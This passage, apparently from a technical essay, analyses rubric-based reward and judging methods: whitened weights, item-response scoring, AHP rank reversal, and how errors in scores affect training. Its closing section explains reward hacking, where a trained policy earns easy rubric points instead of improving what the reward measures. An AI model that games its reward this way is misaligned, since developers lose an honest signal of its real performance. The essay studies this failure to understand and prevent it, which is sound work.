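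As with halo, correlated errors limit what extra criteria can add. If *m* criteria have the same signal, noise variance σ² and weight, and every pair's noise has a correlation of ρ, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{m\mu^2}{\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}$$

With a correlation of 0.3, 20 criteria give only 3.0 times the ratio of one, and adding more can never raise this above 3.3.

### Whitened weights

The weights that maximise the ratio are proportional to Σ<sup>−1</sup>μ. Computing them requires μ, and a developer can't estimate μ without knowing which responses are better. Shen and colleagues therefore use *whitened uniform* weights, which need only Σ:

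$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf 1$$

Here **1** is a list of ones. Multiplying the votes by Σ<sup>−1/2</sup> turns them into uncorrelated votes with equal variance, and the formula gives each of them the same weight.

Suppose two criteria have correlation *r* and a third is independent of both, all with a variance of 1. The matrix is

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&r&0\\ r&1&0\\ 0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying (1, 1, 0) by Σ gives (1 + *r*) times the same vector, so Σ<sup>−1/2</sup> divides it by √(1 + *r*). The two correlated criteria each get a weight of 1/√(1 + *r*), and the third gets 1. If all three have equally strong signals, the best weights are instead 1/(1 + *r*) for each of the pair and 1 for the third. The table shows the pair's combined weight.

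| Correlation *r* | Equal weights | Whitened weights | Best weights for equal signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.63 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.49 | 1.11 |
| Approaching 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |

So two near-perfect duplicates together still count as √2 votes, when they should count as one. With *k* duplicates the total is √*k*, so a model can more than triple a criterion's influence by restating it nine times.

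This follows from how the proof handles the missing μ. It fixes the length of the vector Σ<sup>−1/2</sup>μ, allows any direction without negative components, and picks the weights that do best in the worst case. Those weights are exactly optimal only if each of the correlated criteria has √(1 + *r*) times the signal of the independent one. The formula therefore treats each duplicate as having up to 1.41 times the signal of an unrepeated criterion. The worst-case guarantee is also weak. With *m* criteria, it is only 1/*m* of the best attainable ratio, or 5% for a rubric of 20.

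### Variances, estimates and negative weights

Unequal variances change the weights even when the criteria are uncorrelated, because Σ contains covariances, not correlations. An independent criterion gets a weight of 1 divided by its standard deviation. If half of the responses pass one criterion and 95% pass another, the standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.22, and the second criterion gets 2.3 times the weight of the first. A pass rate of 5% has the same effect as one of 95%, so a trivial point that hardly any response makes could get a large weight. Standardising the verdicts first would prevent this.

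Σ is also difficult to estimate. With only the eight sample responses as data, the estimated matrix for 20 criteria would have a rank of at most seven, so it would have no inverse. Shen and colleagues prove that the estimate is stable with enough responses, provided no combination of criteria has zero variance.

The bound also requires the covariance of the noise, but the researchers propose to estimate Σ from unlabelled verdicts, which contain signal as well as noise. Suppose two criteria are each right 80% of the time, a third is right 55% of the time, and their errors are independent. The verdicts of the two good criteria still have a correlation of 0.36, because both tend to be right. Whitening the unlabelled verdicts gives each good criterion a weight of 0.84 and the weak one 0.95, whereas the best weights are 0.94, 0.94 and 0.10.

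Some whitened weights can be negative, which RRD's definition of a rubric score doesn't allow. For example, a rubric might have five independent criteria, each of which half of the responses pass, and a sixth, such as "The answer is good overall", that a response passes if it passes most of the other five. The formula gives the five a weight of 1.22 each and the sixth −0.34, so passing the sixth lowers the score.

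### Judging results

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B each applied criteria they had written themselves, although the writer usually saw another model's responses as well. Four of the eight samples came from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tests used 350 JudgeBench pairs, in which GPT-4o wrote both responses, and 10,200 human preferences from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
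|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| RRD, model-assigned weights | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| RRD, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Most of the improvement over rubrics written from the prompt alone comes from better criteria. For GPT-4o on JudgeBench, seeing sample responses added 23.9 points. Splitting and filtering the criteria added another 3.2, assuming that the simpler rubrics also had equal weights. Whitening then added 3.3 points over equal weights, but only 0.9 points, or three of the 350 pairs, over weights the model chose.

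Even the 3.3 points may not all come from correcting correlations. With equal weights, a response's score depends only on how many criteria it passes, so ties are common, while whitened weights almost never produce them. Shen and colleagues count a response as preferred only if its score is strictly higher, and they don't explain how they scored ties. If ties counted as errors, almost any unequal weights would have raised accuracy.

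*Not All Criteria Matter* compares the methods more cleanly, using the same criteria and verdicts for each and giving half credit for ties. Whitened weights beat equal weights on all six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 2.7 points, though Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting did even better. Correcting for correlation therefore seems to help a little on average.

The choice of sample responses mattered more than the choice of weights. These are GPT-4o's results on JudgeBench:

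| Source of the sample responses | Equal weights | Whitened weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro only | 66.6% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o only | 57.4% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 60.3% |

When GPT-4o was given only its own responses, RRD with equal weights was barely better than no rubric. Part of the headline gain therefore depends on Gemini's responses. GPT-4o may have used them to work out what a correct answer contains and written that into the criteria. Without Gemini's responses, whitening helped more, by 4.9 points.

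Whitening also reduced the accuracy lost with longer rubrics. When RRD stopped after 20 rejected proposals instead of 15, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with whitened ones. The researchers used the limit of 15 throughout, and it was the best of the four they tried on this benchmark, so the main figures may be slightly inflated.

### Training results

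Shen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 real user prompts, using a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, and GPT-OSS-120B judged the responses against them. Qwen's reward rose by about 150% to 160% with whitened RRD and by 10% to 20% with simpler rubrics. These increases aren't comparable, because each policy's reward comes from its own rubrics, and rubrics that responses initially fail leave more room for improvement.

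Two outside benchmarks with their own criteria are more informative. BiGGen Bench covers general assistant tasks, and HealthBench-Hard contains the more difficult HealthBench conversations.

| Benchmark and policy | Before training | Simpler rubrics, with samples | RRD, equal | RRD, model-assigned | RRD, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiGGen Bench, Qwen | 77.9 | 79.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 82.8 |
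| BiGGen Bench, Llama | 67.0 | 66.9 | 68.6 | 68.0 | 71.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard, Qwen | 55.9 | 59.3 | 60.1 | 60.9 | 61.7 |
| HealthBench-Hard, Llama | 37.1 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 48.5 | 49.3 |

Whitening added 1.5 to 2.5 points over equal weights, while the new criteria added 0.4 to 2.1 over the simpler rubrics. So in training, reweighting mattered about as much as splitting and filtering. Results were less consistent in the training runs in *Not All Criteria Matter*. Whitened weights beat equal weights by 1.4 to 2.7 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, after correcting for length. On Arena-Hard, after correcting for style, they scored 1.2 and 0.2 points higher than equal weights for two policies and 0.9 lower for the third.

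### Is the stronger model's response better?

The bound holds only if every criterion tends to favour better responses. RRD has no labels to check this, so its filter uses the strength of the model that wrote each response instead. If a criterion favours Llama-3-8B's responses over GPT-4o's, the filter treats the criterion as wrong.

This is a reasonable guess for a mathematics problem. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail where people prefer caution, brevity, honest uncertainty or a refusal. They recommend switching the filter off there, or checking each criterion against several strong models. They call the filter a sanity check and not a core part of RRD, but their ablations don't include a version without it.

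In one of their examples, a user asks for a sales email that is as short as possible. The initial rubric sets a limit of 100 words. The final rubric has 30 criteria, including ones for case studies, statistics, a metaphor and a description of the optimisation process. Only one is for brevity, and the word limit is gone. The example doesn't show which step removed it, but if GPT-4o's emails were longer than Llama's, the filter would have rejected any strict limit.

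The filter also lets through criteria that the stronger model satisfies for irrelevant reasons. If GPT-4o uses more headings than Llama, a criterion that rewards headings passes the filter whether or not the user wants headings.

### Rubric Response Theory

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, take a different approach and borrow from the statistics of school tests. Their Rubric Response Theory (RRT) treats each verdict as evidence about one hidden number, the response's overall quality *z*. The probability that a response passes criterion *j* is

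$$P_j=\Phi\bigl(a_j(z-b_j)\bigr)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty *b* is the quality at which a response has an even chance of passing, and the discrimination *a* determines how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and training updates the network as the policy changes. RRT then finds the *z* that best explains all the verdicts on a response, given a standard normal distribution of quality beforehand, and uses it as the reward.

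Suppose an easy criterion has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 2, and both have a discrimination of 1. A response that passes only the hard criterion gets a reward of 0.62, and one that passes only the easy criterion gets 0.43. An equal-weight sum would give them the same score. If RRT used a logistic curve instead of Φ, difficulty would no longer affect the ranking, and RRT would rank responses by a weighted sum with the discriminations as weights.

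The researchers tested RRT on four sets of rubrics, three written by models and one by people. GPT-5.5 gave the verdicts but wrote none of the rubrics. Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria on average after training with RRT than after training with the ordinary weighted sum. The other two policies showed no similar gain, with RRT 0.2 points behind for Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 ahead for Llama-3.1-8B. Each condition had only one training run. Training with RRT led to shorter responses than training with the weighted sum in all 12 combinations of policy and dataset.

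The outcome measure, the share of criteria met, has its own weakness here because it counts each criterion equally. A policy that satisfies three versions of one requirement gets credit for all three.

RRT can also reduce the number of criteria to be judged by selecting those whose verdicts should be most informative about quality. With half of the criteria, it came within 0.1 points of the ordinary sum with all of them, while the ordinary sum did 2.3 points worse with a random half. But the selection rule assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is known, so it may well choose two informative criteria that duplicate each other.

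Yazdani and colleagues checked that assumption. Overall quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. Among the criteria with the most similar wording, 14% to 24% of pairs were more correlated than the model could explain, compared with 10% to 12% expected by chance. RRT counts both criteria in such a pair in full, as separate pieces of evidence.

### The same correlation, opposite corrections

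RRT and whitening treat correlated criteria in opposite ways. In the example with two correlated criteria and an independent third, whitening gives the third the largest weight. RRT's model assumes one underlying quality, so it tends to treat the first two as good measures of that quality because they correlate. It tends to give the third, which correlates with neither, a low discrimination and little influence. Either approach could be right, and the verdicts alone aren't enough to determine which.

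Shen and colleagues compare RRD to a physician who knows that two blood tests both signal inflammation and doesn't count them as independent evidence. That reasoning is sound for evidence, but working code and tests are more like two diseases that often occur together, since a patient who has both still has two diseases.

Suppose a user values five criteria equally. Three of them (working code, tests and documentation) correlate with one another at 0.8, and the other two are uncorrelated with anything else. Whitening gives each of the first three a weight of 0.62 and each of the other two a weight of 1. A response that meets only the first three therefore scores 1.86 and loses to one that meets only the other two, which scores 2. That ranking is wrong here, but it would be correct if the first three criteria were paraphrases of one requirement. The matrix Σ is the same in both cases, so no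 formula that uses only Σ can get both right.

Labelled examples supply some of the missing information. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) compares equal weights with a benchmark's official importance weights and with learned weights that depend on the judge's scores and the type of criterion. Relative to equal weights, the official weights reduced ranking accuracy in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. The learned weights raised it in nine settings and lowered it by 0.19 percentage points in the tenth. But labels can't separate the effects of two qualities that always occur together in the data.

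The simplest correction for redundancy is to group criteria that mean the same thing and divide one weight among the criteria in each group, as with the three explanation criteria in the merge-function rubric. The criteria for working code and tests would keep their full weights however strongly their verdicts correlate. A model or a person has to recognise the paraphrases, and RRD's filter shows that a model can miss an obvious one. But anyone can spot such a mistake by reading the criteria, which isn't enough to check a weight computed from a covariance matrix.

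## When an added response or criterion reverses a ranking

Whitened weights come from a table of verdicts, so they change when the table gets a new row. Grading one more response may therefore change the weights for all of them, and two earlier responses can then swap places even though neither was edited. MCDA researchers call it rank reversal when something that should be irrelevant to comparing two options changes their order.

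The principle of *independence of irrelevant alternatives* rules out this kind of reversal. Someone who prefers A to B when only those two are available should still prefer A to B when C is available too. C may be the best of the three, but its presence doesn't make B better than A. Comparing A with C can, however, give a grader new information about A. If C handles empty lists, and the grader notices for the first time that A crashes on them, the grader should mark A down, whether or not C stays in the pool.

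A similar condition applies to criteria. Adding or deleting a criterion should not change the order of two responses that get the same verdict on it, since it gives no reason to prefer either one.

### A copy that changes the winner

The best-known example of rank reversal comes from AHP. ICW uses AHP only to weight criteria, but people also use it to score the options themselves. In its original form, AHP rescales the options' scores on each criterion so that they add up to one. Belton and Gear found in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (1983) that adding a copy of one option could change the order of the others. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces the systematic study of rank reversal to their paper.

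Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) reproduce a version of the example in *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process*. The three criteria have equal weights.

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Total among three options | Total with a copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
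| Copy of B | 9 | 1 | 9 | | 0.29 |

Among the first three options, B's total is the average of 9/11, 1/11 and 9/18. The copy changes the denominators to 20, 12 and 27, and A overtakes B. If *T*<sub>k</sub> is the sum of all the options' scores on criterion *k*, the gap between A and B is

$$S(A)-S(B)=\frac{1}{3}\left(-\frac{8}{T_1}+\frac{8}{T_2}-\frac{1}{T_3}\right)$$

At first *T*<sub>1</sub> and *T*<sub>2</sub> are both 11, so the first two terms cancel and B wins on the third criterion. The copy of B adds 9 to *T*<sub>1</sub> but only 1 to *T*<sub>2</sub>, so B's eight-point lead on the first criterion shrinks much more than A's eight-point lead on the second. Without the rescaling, A has 18 points and B has 19, no matter how many copies of B there are.

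An added option can reverse the ranking even if it isn't an exact copy of B. In a variant by the decision theorist James Dyer, the added option scores 8, 1 and 8, so it is worse than B on two criteria and equal on the third. A still overtakes B, by 0.37 to 0.30.

Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, attribute the reversal to the link between rescaling and weights. The first criterion's weight of one third originally covered 11 points, so each point was worth 1/33. Adding the copy raises the total to 20 points, so under the same weight each point is worth 1/60. A point on this criterion therefore loses 45% of its value while a point on the second loses 8%, although nobody decided on either change. The mistake resembles range neglect, in which people keep a weight after the range it refers to has changed.

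### Dyer against Saaty

Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, called AHP's rankings arbitrary. He objected to the assumption that criteria can be weighted without looking at the options being compared. He proposed combining AHP with multiattribute utility theory, which includes Keeney and Raiffa's value models, so that the weights and scores refer to the same ranges. Saaty replied that a method isn't arbitrary just because it departs from the axioms of utility theory.

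Saaty's side also argued that reversal is sometimes correct, because a copy can make an option less attractive. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, retell a story about a woman choosing between two hats in a small town. She leans towards the first until the sales clerk finds another just like it. She then switches to the second hat because she doesn't want to meet someone wearing the same one.

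But AHP can reverse rankings even when uniqueness doesn't matter. *PAHAP* (Kang and Stam, 1994) gives the example of two job applicants with equal computer skills. The original method splits that criterion's weight between them, which treats each as half as skilled because the other applied. Kang and Stam accept reversal when scarcity matters or when a new option brings relevant information, but they object that the method makes the same adjustment in every problem. They also cite a case in which deleting the worst option reversed the order of the rest.

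*Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* argues that rank reversal doesn't invalidate the method, but that users have to identify the situations where it is suitable. Even Saaty, in *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*, says the order of independent options must stay the same unless changing the options adds or removes criteria and changes judgments.

Dyer's case is stronger for grading responses. A function that merges two lists doesn't get worse because the model wrote it twice. A developer who wants varied answers may reasonably give repeats less credit, but can do that with an explicit rule. A scoring formula that penalises repeats as a side effect will also penalise them when the developer only wants the best answer.

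### Later versions of the AHP

In what Saaty called the *ideal mode*, the method divides each score by the best score on that criterion instead of by the sum. In the example, adding a copy of B leaves the best score on every criterion at 9, so B stays ahead by 0.70 to 0.67.

A new option can still change the divisor by setting a new best score on a criterion. Suppose an option E scores 12, 1 and 1. If the method now divides every score on the first criterion by 12, A gets 0.66, B gets 0.62 and E gets only 0.41. Adding E puts A ahead of B, even though E loses to both. Saaty and colleagues avoid this by keeping the ideal from the first set of options and letting later options score above one against it. Because the divisor stays fixed, E gets 12/9 on the first criterion and B keeps its lead.

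Wedley and Wijnmalen describe another repair, which keeps the rescaling but changes the weights to match. Each weight grows by the same factor as its criterion's total, which is 20/11, 12/11 and 27/18 in the example with the copy. Rescaled to sum to one, the weights are 0.41, 0.25 and 0.34. B then leads by 0.320 to 0.307, the same ratio as before the copy arrived. In a related method, *linking pins*, the analyst picks one reference option for each criterion, gives it a value of 1 and attaches the weight to that option. Adding or deleting options doesn't matter as long as the reference options stay.

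Multiplicative versions raise each score to the power of its criterion's weight and multiply the results. Dividing B's score by A's then cancels the totals *T*<sub>k</sub>, so no third option can affect their order. Saaty and colleagues object that a small value on a minor criterion can produce a larger factor than a bigger value on a major one. For example, 0.2 to the power of 0.1 is 0.85, while 0.5 to the power of 0.9 is 0.54. The objection is weak because a ranking depends on how the options compare on the same criterion. A more practical problem for rubrics is that a single fail makes the whole product zero, so every criterion acts as a veto.

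Kang and Stam's own method starts by comparing options two at a time. On each criterion, it divides the first option's score by the sum of both scores, then takes the weighted average across criteria. In Belton and Gear's example, B gets 0.51 against A whatever other options are in the set. But the pairwise results can conflict when they are combined into a ranking. Take three options with scores of (9, 3, 1), (3, 1, 9) and (1, 9, 3). With equal weights, the first beats the second by 0.53 to 0.47, the second beats the third by the same margin, and the third beats the first, so no ranking can agree with all three results. Kang and Stam rule out reversals only if the judgments meet certain consistency conditions.

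### Why a fixed rubric is safe

Adding a response C can't reverse an AI judge's ranking of responses A and B if the criteria and weights are fixed and the judge grades each response separately. The difference between the scores of A and B then depends only on the weights and the judge's verdicts on those two responses.

*PEJWAK* (2026) introduces a new MCDA method and proves the corresponding result for its scores. If the weights, the ends of each scale and the direction of each criterion don't depend on the options, an option's score doesn't depend on which others are present. When the ends do depend on the options, reversals can happen but don't always. In one of the paper's data sets, every deletion moved an end of at least one scale, yet five deletions reversed no rankings.

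Pass/fail verdicts meet the condition on scales because the ends are always 0 and 1. A judge that writes its rubric from the prompt alone meets the condition on criteria. ICW meets the condition on weights because *Not All Criteria Matter* computes them from the prompt and the rubric and uses the same weights for every response. A judge can still give different verdicts when it grades the same response twice, but that is random error and does not depend on C.

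### Criteria written from the group

A developer gives up this protection by letting the judge write criteria from the responses it is about to grade. AudioRubrics, the method in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), does this at every step of training Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer questions about speech, music and other sounds. Gemini-3.1-Pro writes and applies the criteria, so the rubrics are self-written, although the model being trained is a different one.

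Before training, Gemini listens to each recording, reads the question and the correct answer, and writes one weighted criterion for each of several fixed aspects of quality. Each time the question comes up in training, the rubric changes as follows:

1. The policy writes eight responses.
2. Gemini reads them together with the current rubric and proposes new criteria, some of which describe flaws it has noticed.
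3. It gives every response a verdict on every old and new criterion.
4. The program deletes the criteria on which all eight responses got the same verdict. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their verdicts and keeps those at the top, up to a limit.
5. Gemini assigns new weights to the criteria that remain.

The surviving criteria carry over to the next time the question comes up. This is meant to keep the reward informative once the policy improves enough to meet the original criteria every time. The trained model scored 65.9% on MMSU, a test of spoken-language understanding, compared with 60.6% for the original Qwen model. That gain also reflects a reward for correct answers and a penalty for long reasoning. It doesn't measure how often the changing rubric reversed the order of two responses.

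Still, a simple example shows how a reversal could happen. Suppose a judge is grading the two merge functions, and A leads B by 8 points to 7. A third response states its running time, so the judge adds a criterion for that, with a weight of 3. B also states its running time and A doesn't, so B now leads by 10 points to 8.

If the user wants to know the running time, the reversal is the useful kind of criteria drift, and Saaty's rule would allow it because the third response introduced a criterion. If the user doesn't care, the reversal is a fault, because the judge changed its ranking over an irrelevant criterion.

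Step 4 is harder to defend on these grounds. A pass/fail criterion that a share *p* of the responses pass has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is largest when half of them pass. Suppose the limit leaves room for only one of two criteria, and A passes only the first while B passes only the second. If four of the eight responses pass the first and one passes the second, the standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.33, so the first criterion stays, which favours A. If the other six responses are replaced and the pass counts are reversed, the second criterion stays, which favours B. Neither group of responses contains evidence about which criterion the user values more.

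Recursive Rubric Decomposition, the method of Shen and colleagues, depends on other responses in a more limited way. It uses eight sample responses to determine its rubric, and these need not include the two being compared. Once the rubric and its weights are final, adding responses can't reverse a ranking, but a different set of eight could have. The method leaves a criterion whole if two of the eight satisfy it and splits it if three do. Splitting the explanation criterion this way, without dividing its weight, would put B ahead of A.

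### Dropping criteria that tie

The first half of step 4 looks harmless, because a criterion on which all responses tie favours none of them. Wedley and Wijnmalen prove that dropping such a criterion is harmless if the other weights grow in proportion to fill its share. If that share is *c* of the total weight, every gap between two scores is divided by 1 − *c*, so the ranking stays the same. For example, both merge functions include tests. Dropping that criterion changes the scores from 8/12 and 7/12 to 5/9 and 4/9, and A stays ahead.

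Removing a criterion on which two options tie preserves their ranking if the remaining weights keep their proportions. Finan and Hurley showed in 2002 that the ranking can reverse if they don't. In their example, two main criteria have weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The first has three parts with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the two options tie on the largest part. The second option leads by 0.523 to 0.477. If an analyst deletes the tied part and divides its weight between the other two parts of the same main criterion, their combined weight rises from 0.22 to 0.55, while the other main criterion stays at 0.45. The first option then leads by 0.51 to 0.49.

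The same thing could happen in a rubric that reserves, say, 55% of the weight for accuracy and 45% for presentation. If every response passes the main accuracy criterion and the program drops it, the minor accuracy criteria take on its weight. In AudioRubrics, Gemini sets new weights after the deletions and doesn't have to keep the old proportions. Saaty and colleagues recommend keeping a tied criterion and giving every option a zero on it. This works for rubrics too, because the criterion keeps its weight and adds the same amount to every score.

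### Weights computed from the pool

With whitened weights, a ranking can change even when the criteria and verdicts stay the same. In the earlier example of five criteria, three correlate with one another and the other two are independent of everything. One response passes only the three correlated criteria, and another passes only the two independent ones. If the pool of responses shows no correlation, the first response wins by 3 to 2. If the three correlate at *r*, the first response's score is 3/√(1 + 2*r*), which falls below 2 once *r* exceeds 0.625. Adding responses that pass all three or fail all three raises the correlation, and enough of them will put the second response ahead.

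The covariance depends on both the rubric and the models that wrote the responses, although Shen and colleagues describe it as a property of the rubric rather than of any particular pair of responses. A developer can prevent reversals within a prompt by estimating the covariance once, on a fixed sample, and never updating it. Adding a response then can't change the weights, though they may suit that sample better than the responses the judge later grades.

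### Normalising totals and normalising criteria

GRPO also uses the whole group, but it preserves the order of the rewards because it shifts and rescales every total by the same amounts. An added response can move another response from above the average to below it, but it can't reverse the order of two others.

Normalising each criterion separately, before adding, doesn't have this guarantee. The gap between two responses becomes

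$$S(A)-S(B)=\sum_k\frac{w_k}{s_k}\,[v_k(A)-v_k(B)]$$

where *s*<sub>k</sub> is the standard deviation of the group's verdicts on criterion *k*. The effective weight of a criterion is now *w*<sub>k</sub>/*s*<sub>k</sub>, which depends on how many responses pass it.

Belton and Gear's reversal then reappears with the merge functions. Suppose a group contains A, B and three other responses that have no explanation or tidy layout, one of which has working code. The added sixth response is an exact copy of A. The weights are the original ones, and tests don't matter because A and B both have them.

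| Criterion | Weight | Response that passes | Passes among five | Effective weight | Passes among six | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code runs | 5 | A | 2 | 10.21 | 3 | 10.00 |
| Explains the approach | 3 | B | 1 | 7.50 | 1 | 8.05 |
| Tidy layout | 1 | B | 1 | 2.50 | 1 | 2.68 |

Among five responses, A leads B by 10.21 to 10.00. Adding a copy of A puts B ahead by 10.73 to 10.00, because the copy makes B's explanation and layout rarer in the group and the formula gives rarer features more credit.

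Criteria may need a common scale, for example when a judge gives some scores out of 5 and others out of 100. Dividing each score by its maximum provides one without using the rest of the group's scores. Pass/fail verdicts already share a scale, so normalising each criterion separately only adds the risk of a reversal.

### Comparing responses with one another

All these reversals come from formulas, so a developer can find them by reading the code. If a judge sees several responses in one prompt, its verdict on each may also depend on the others. A workable function with a brief explanation may seem fine by itself but thin next to a long tutorial. A *decoy* is an option that makes another look better by being clearly worse than it in some respect. For example, shops can use an overpriced product as a decoy to sell a slightly cheaper one.

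Only an experiment can show whether a given judge reacts to decoys. A researcher could have the judge rank A and B alone, then with an added version of B that is slightly worse on every criterion, and then with a similarly weakened version of A instead. The researcher would make each request in a separate conversation and vary the order of the responses. They would also repeat the two-response condition to find out how often the judge reverses itself without a decoy. The order effects that Pan and colleagues found are a reason to expect some sensitivity to context.

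Even when a judge sees only two responses at a time, other responses can affect how those two rank. Suppose a developer has the judge compare every pair and ranks the responses by their number of wins. If the verdicts are *transitive*, meaning that a response that beats B also beats everything B beats, then a response A that beats B ranks above it in any pool, because A has all of B's wins plus its win over B. If the verdicts are circular, adding a response can put B ahead. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so that each has one win. Now add a response D that gets the same results as C against A and B. B then has two wins and A still has one, so A ranks below B despite beating it.

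A judge that reads every response correctly can still rank them in a circle if it prefers whichever response wins on more criteria. Suppose three options score (9, 3, 1), (3, 1, 9) and (1, 9, 3) on the same three criteria. The first beats the second on two criteria, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. When given no rule for trade-offs, GPT-6.1-sol chose the side favored by more criteria in 66% of Pan and colleagues' two-against-one conflicts. If it did so at the same rate, and independently, for each pair of these options, it would complete the circle about 29% of the time (0.66<sup>3</sup>). This figure is an extrapolation, because their test didn't use triples.

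Circles of this kind can arise only when criteria have at least three levels. On pass/fail criteria, the response that wins on more criteria is the one that passes more, and ranking by number of passes can't produce a circle. Neither can ranking by any fixed weighted sum. A developer who prefers direct comparison can also compare every response with the same reference answer, as AlpacaEval does with models. Adding a response then doesn't change the existing results, although a different reference answer might have produced a different order.

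### A criterion that both responses fail

ICW is safe from added responses, but an added criterion can reverse its rankings. The following is a calculation, not an experimental result. Suppose a rubric has three criteria, *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and *c*<sub>3</sub>, in strictly decreasing importance, and ICW counts every win in a comparison as a ratio of 2. The matrix is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&2\\ 1/2&1&2\\ 1/2&1/2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

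Its principal eigenvector, for *K* strictly ranked criteria and a ratio of α, makes each weight α<sup>−2/K</sup> times the one above it. Here that factor is 4<sup>−1/3</sup>, or 0.630, so the weights are in the ratio 1 : 0.630 : 0.397. A response that passes only *c*<sub>2</sub> and *c*<sub>3</sub> therefore beats one that passes only *c*<sub>1</sub>, by 1.027 to 1.

Now the judge adds a criterion that falls between *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> in importance, and both responses fail it. With four criteria, the factor rises to 4<sup>−1/4</sup>, or 0.707.

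| Criterion | Weight with three criteria | Weight with four criteria | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c*<sub>1</sub> | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New criterion | | 0.707 | 0 | 0 |
| *c*<sub>2</sub> | 0.630 | 0.500 | 0 | 1 |
| *c*<sub>3</sub> | 0.397 | 0.354 | 0 | 1 |
| Total of the first response | 1 | 1 | | |
| Total of the second response | 1.027 | 0.854 | | |

The first response now wins, although the new criterion gives it no advantage. The new criterion only pushes *c*<sub>2</sub> and *c*<sub>3</sub> further below *c*<sub>1</sub>. If the new criterion had ranked first, third or last, the second response would have kept its lead.

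The weighting model gave the same answer both times it compared *c*<sub>1</sub> with *c*<sub>2</sub>. One could argue that finding a criterion that ranks between them suggests they are far apart, but a model can nearly always think of another criterion of middling importance, and whether it does so depends on how finely it divides the task.

ICW's consistency check doesn't catch the problem, because the comparisons contain no contradiction and the consistency ratio is about 0.05 with either rubric. Replacing the eigenvector with the main alternative, the geometric mean of each row, doesn't help either, because it gives the same weights here. The problem arises because every win gets the same ratio, which makes the entries of the matrix slightly inconsistent with one another. The eigenvector can therefore match them only approximately, and each new criterion changes the approximation. If the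 entries were perfectly consistent, the ratio of any two criteria's weights would equal the matrix entry comparing them, whatever other criteria the rubric contained.

A developer can check for such reversals without querying the model again. For each criterion on which the two leading responses tie, the developer can delete that criterion's row and column from the stored matrix, recompute the weights and see whether the winner changes.

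## What training does with errors in the score

If a developer uses rubric scores to pick the best of several responses, a faulty score affects only that choice. In training, the same fault affects repeated updates, and the policy shifts toward whatever the fault rewards. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a policy raises its reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. The policy doesn't have to intend this, because the updates reinforce any response that scores above its group's average.

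### Cheap points first

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that training tends to target the criteria that are easiest to satisfy. A weighted sum gives a pass the same credit however hard it was to achieve, so the policy gains most from criteria where a small change in behaviour earns a lot of weight.

Suppose the merge function is hard for the policy, and only 2% of its responses have working code. Half have tests, half have an explanation and half have a tidy layout. Suppose also that the policy has one adjustable number per criterion, which sets the log-odds of a pass. If the criterion has weight *w* and pass rate *p*, a small increase in that number raises the expected score in proportion to

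$$w\,p\,(1-p)$$

| Criterion | Weight | Pass rate | Push from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code runs | 5 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Includes tests | 3 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Explains the approach | 3 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Tidy layout | 1 | 50% | 0.25 |

Working code has the largest weight, but training pushes towards it the least. It would need a weight of about 38 for the push to match the one towards tests. If the judge splits the explanation criterion into three worth 3 points each, and responses pass or fail all three together, the push towards explanations rises to 2.25, which is 23 times the push towards working code.

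The training pressure to add explanations fades once nearly every response has one, so in this simple model training would eventually improve the code. Lasting harm occurs when earning the easy points worsens something the rubric doesn't measure. Generic criteria add to the problem. *Rubric Dropout* points out that requirements such as good organisation recur across many prompts, so a single habit can earn points on all of them.

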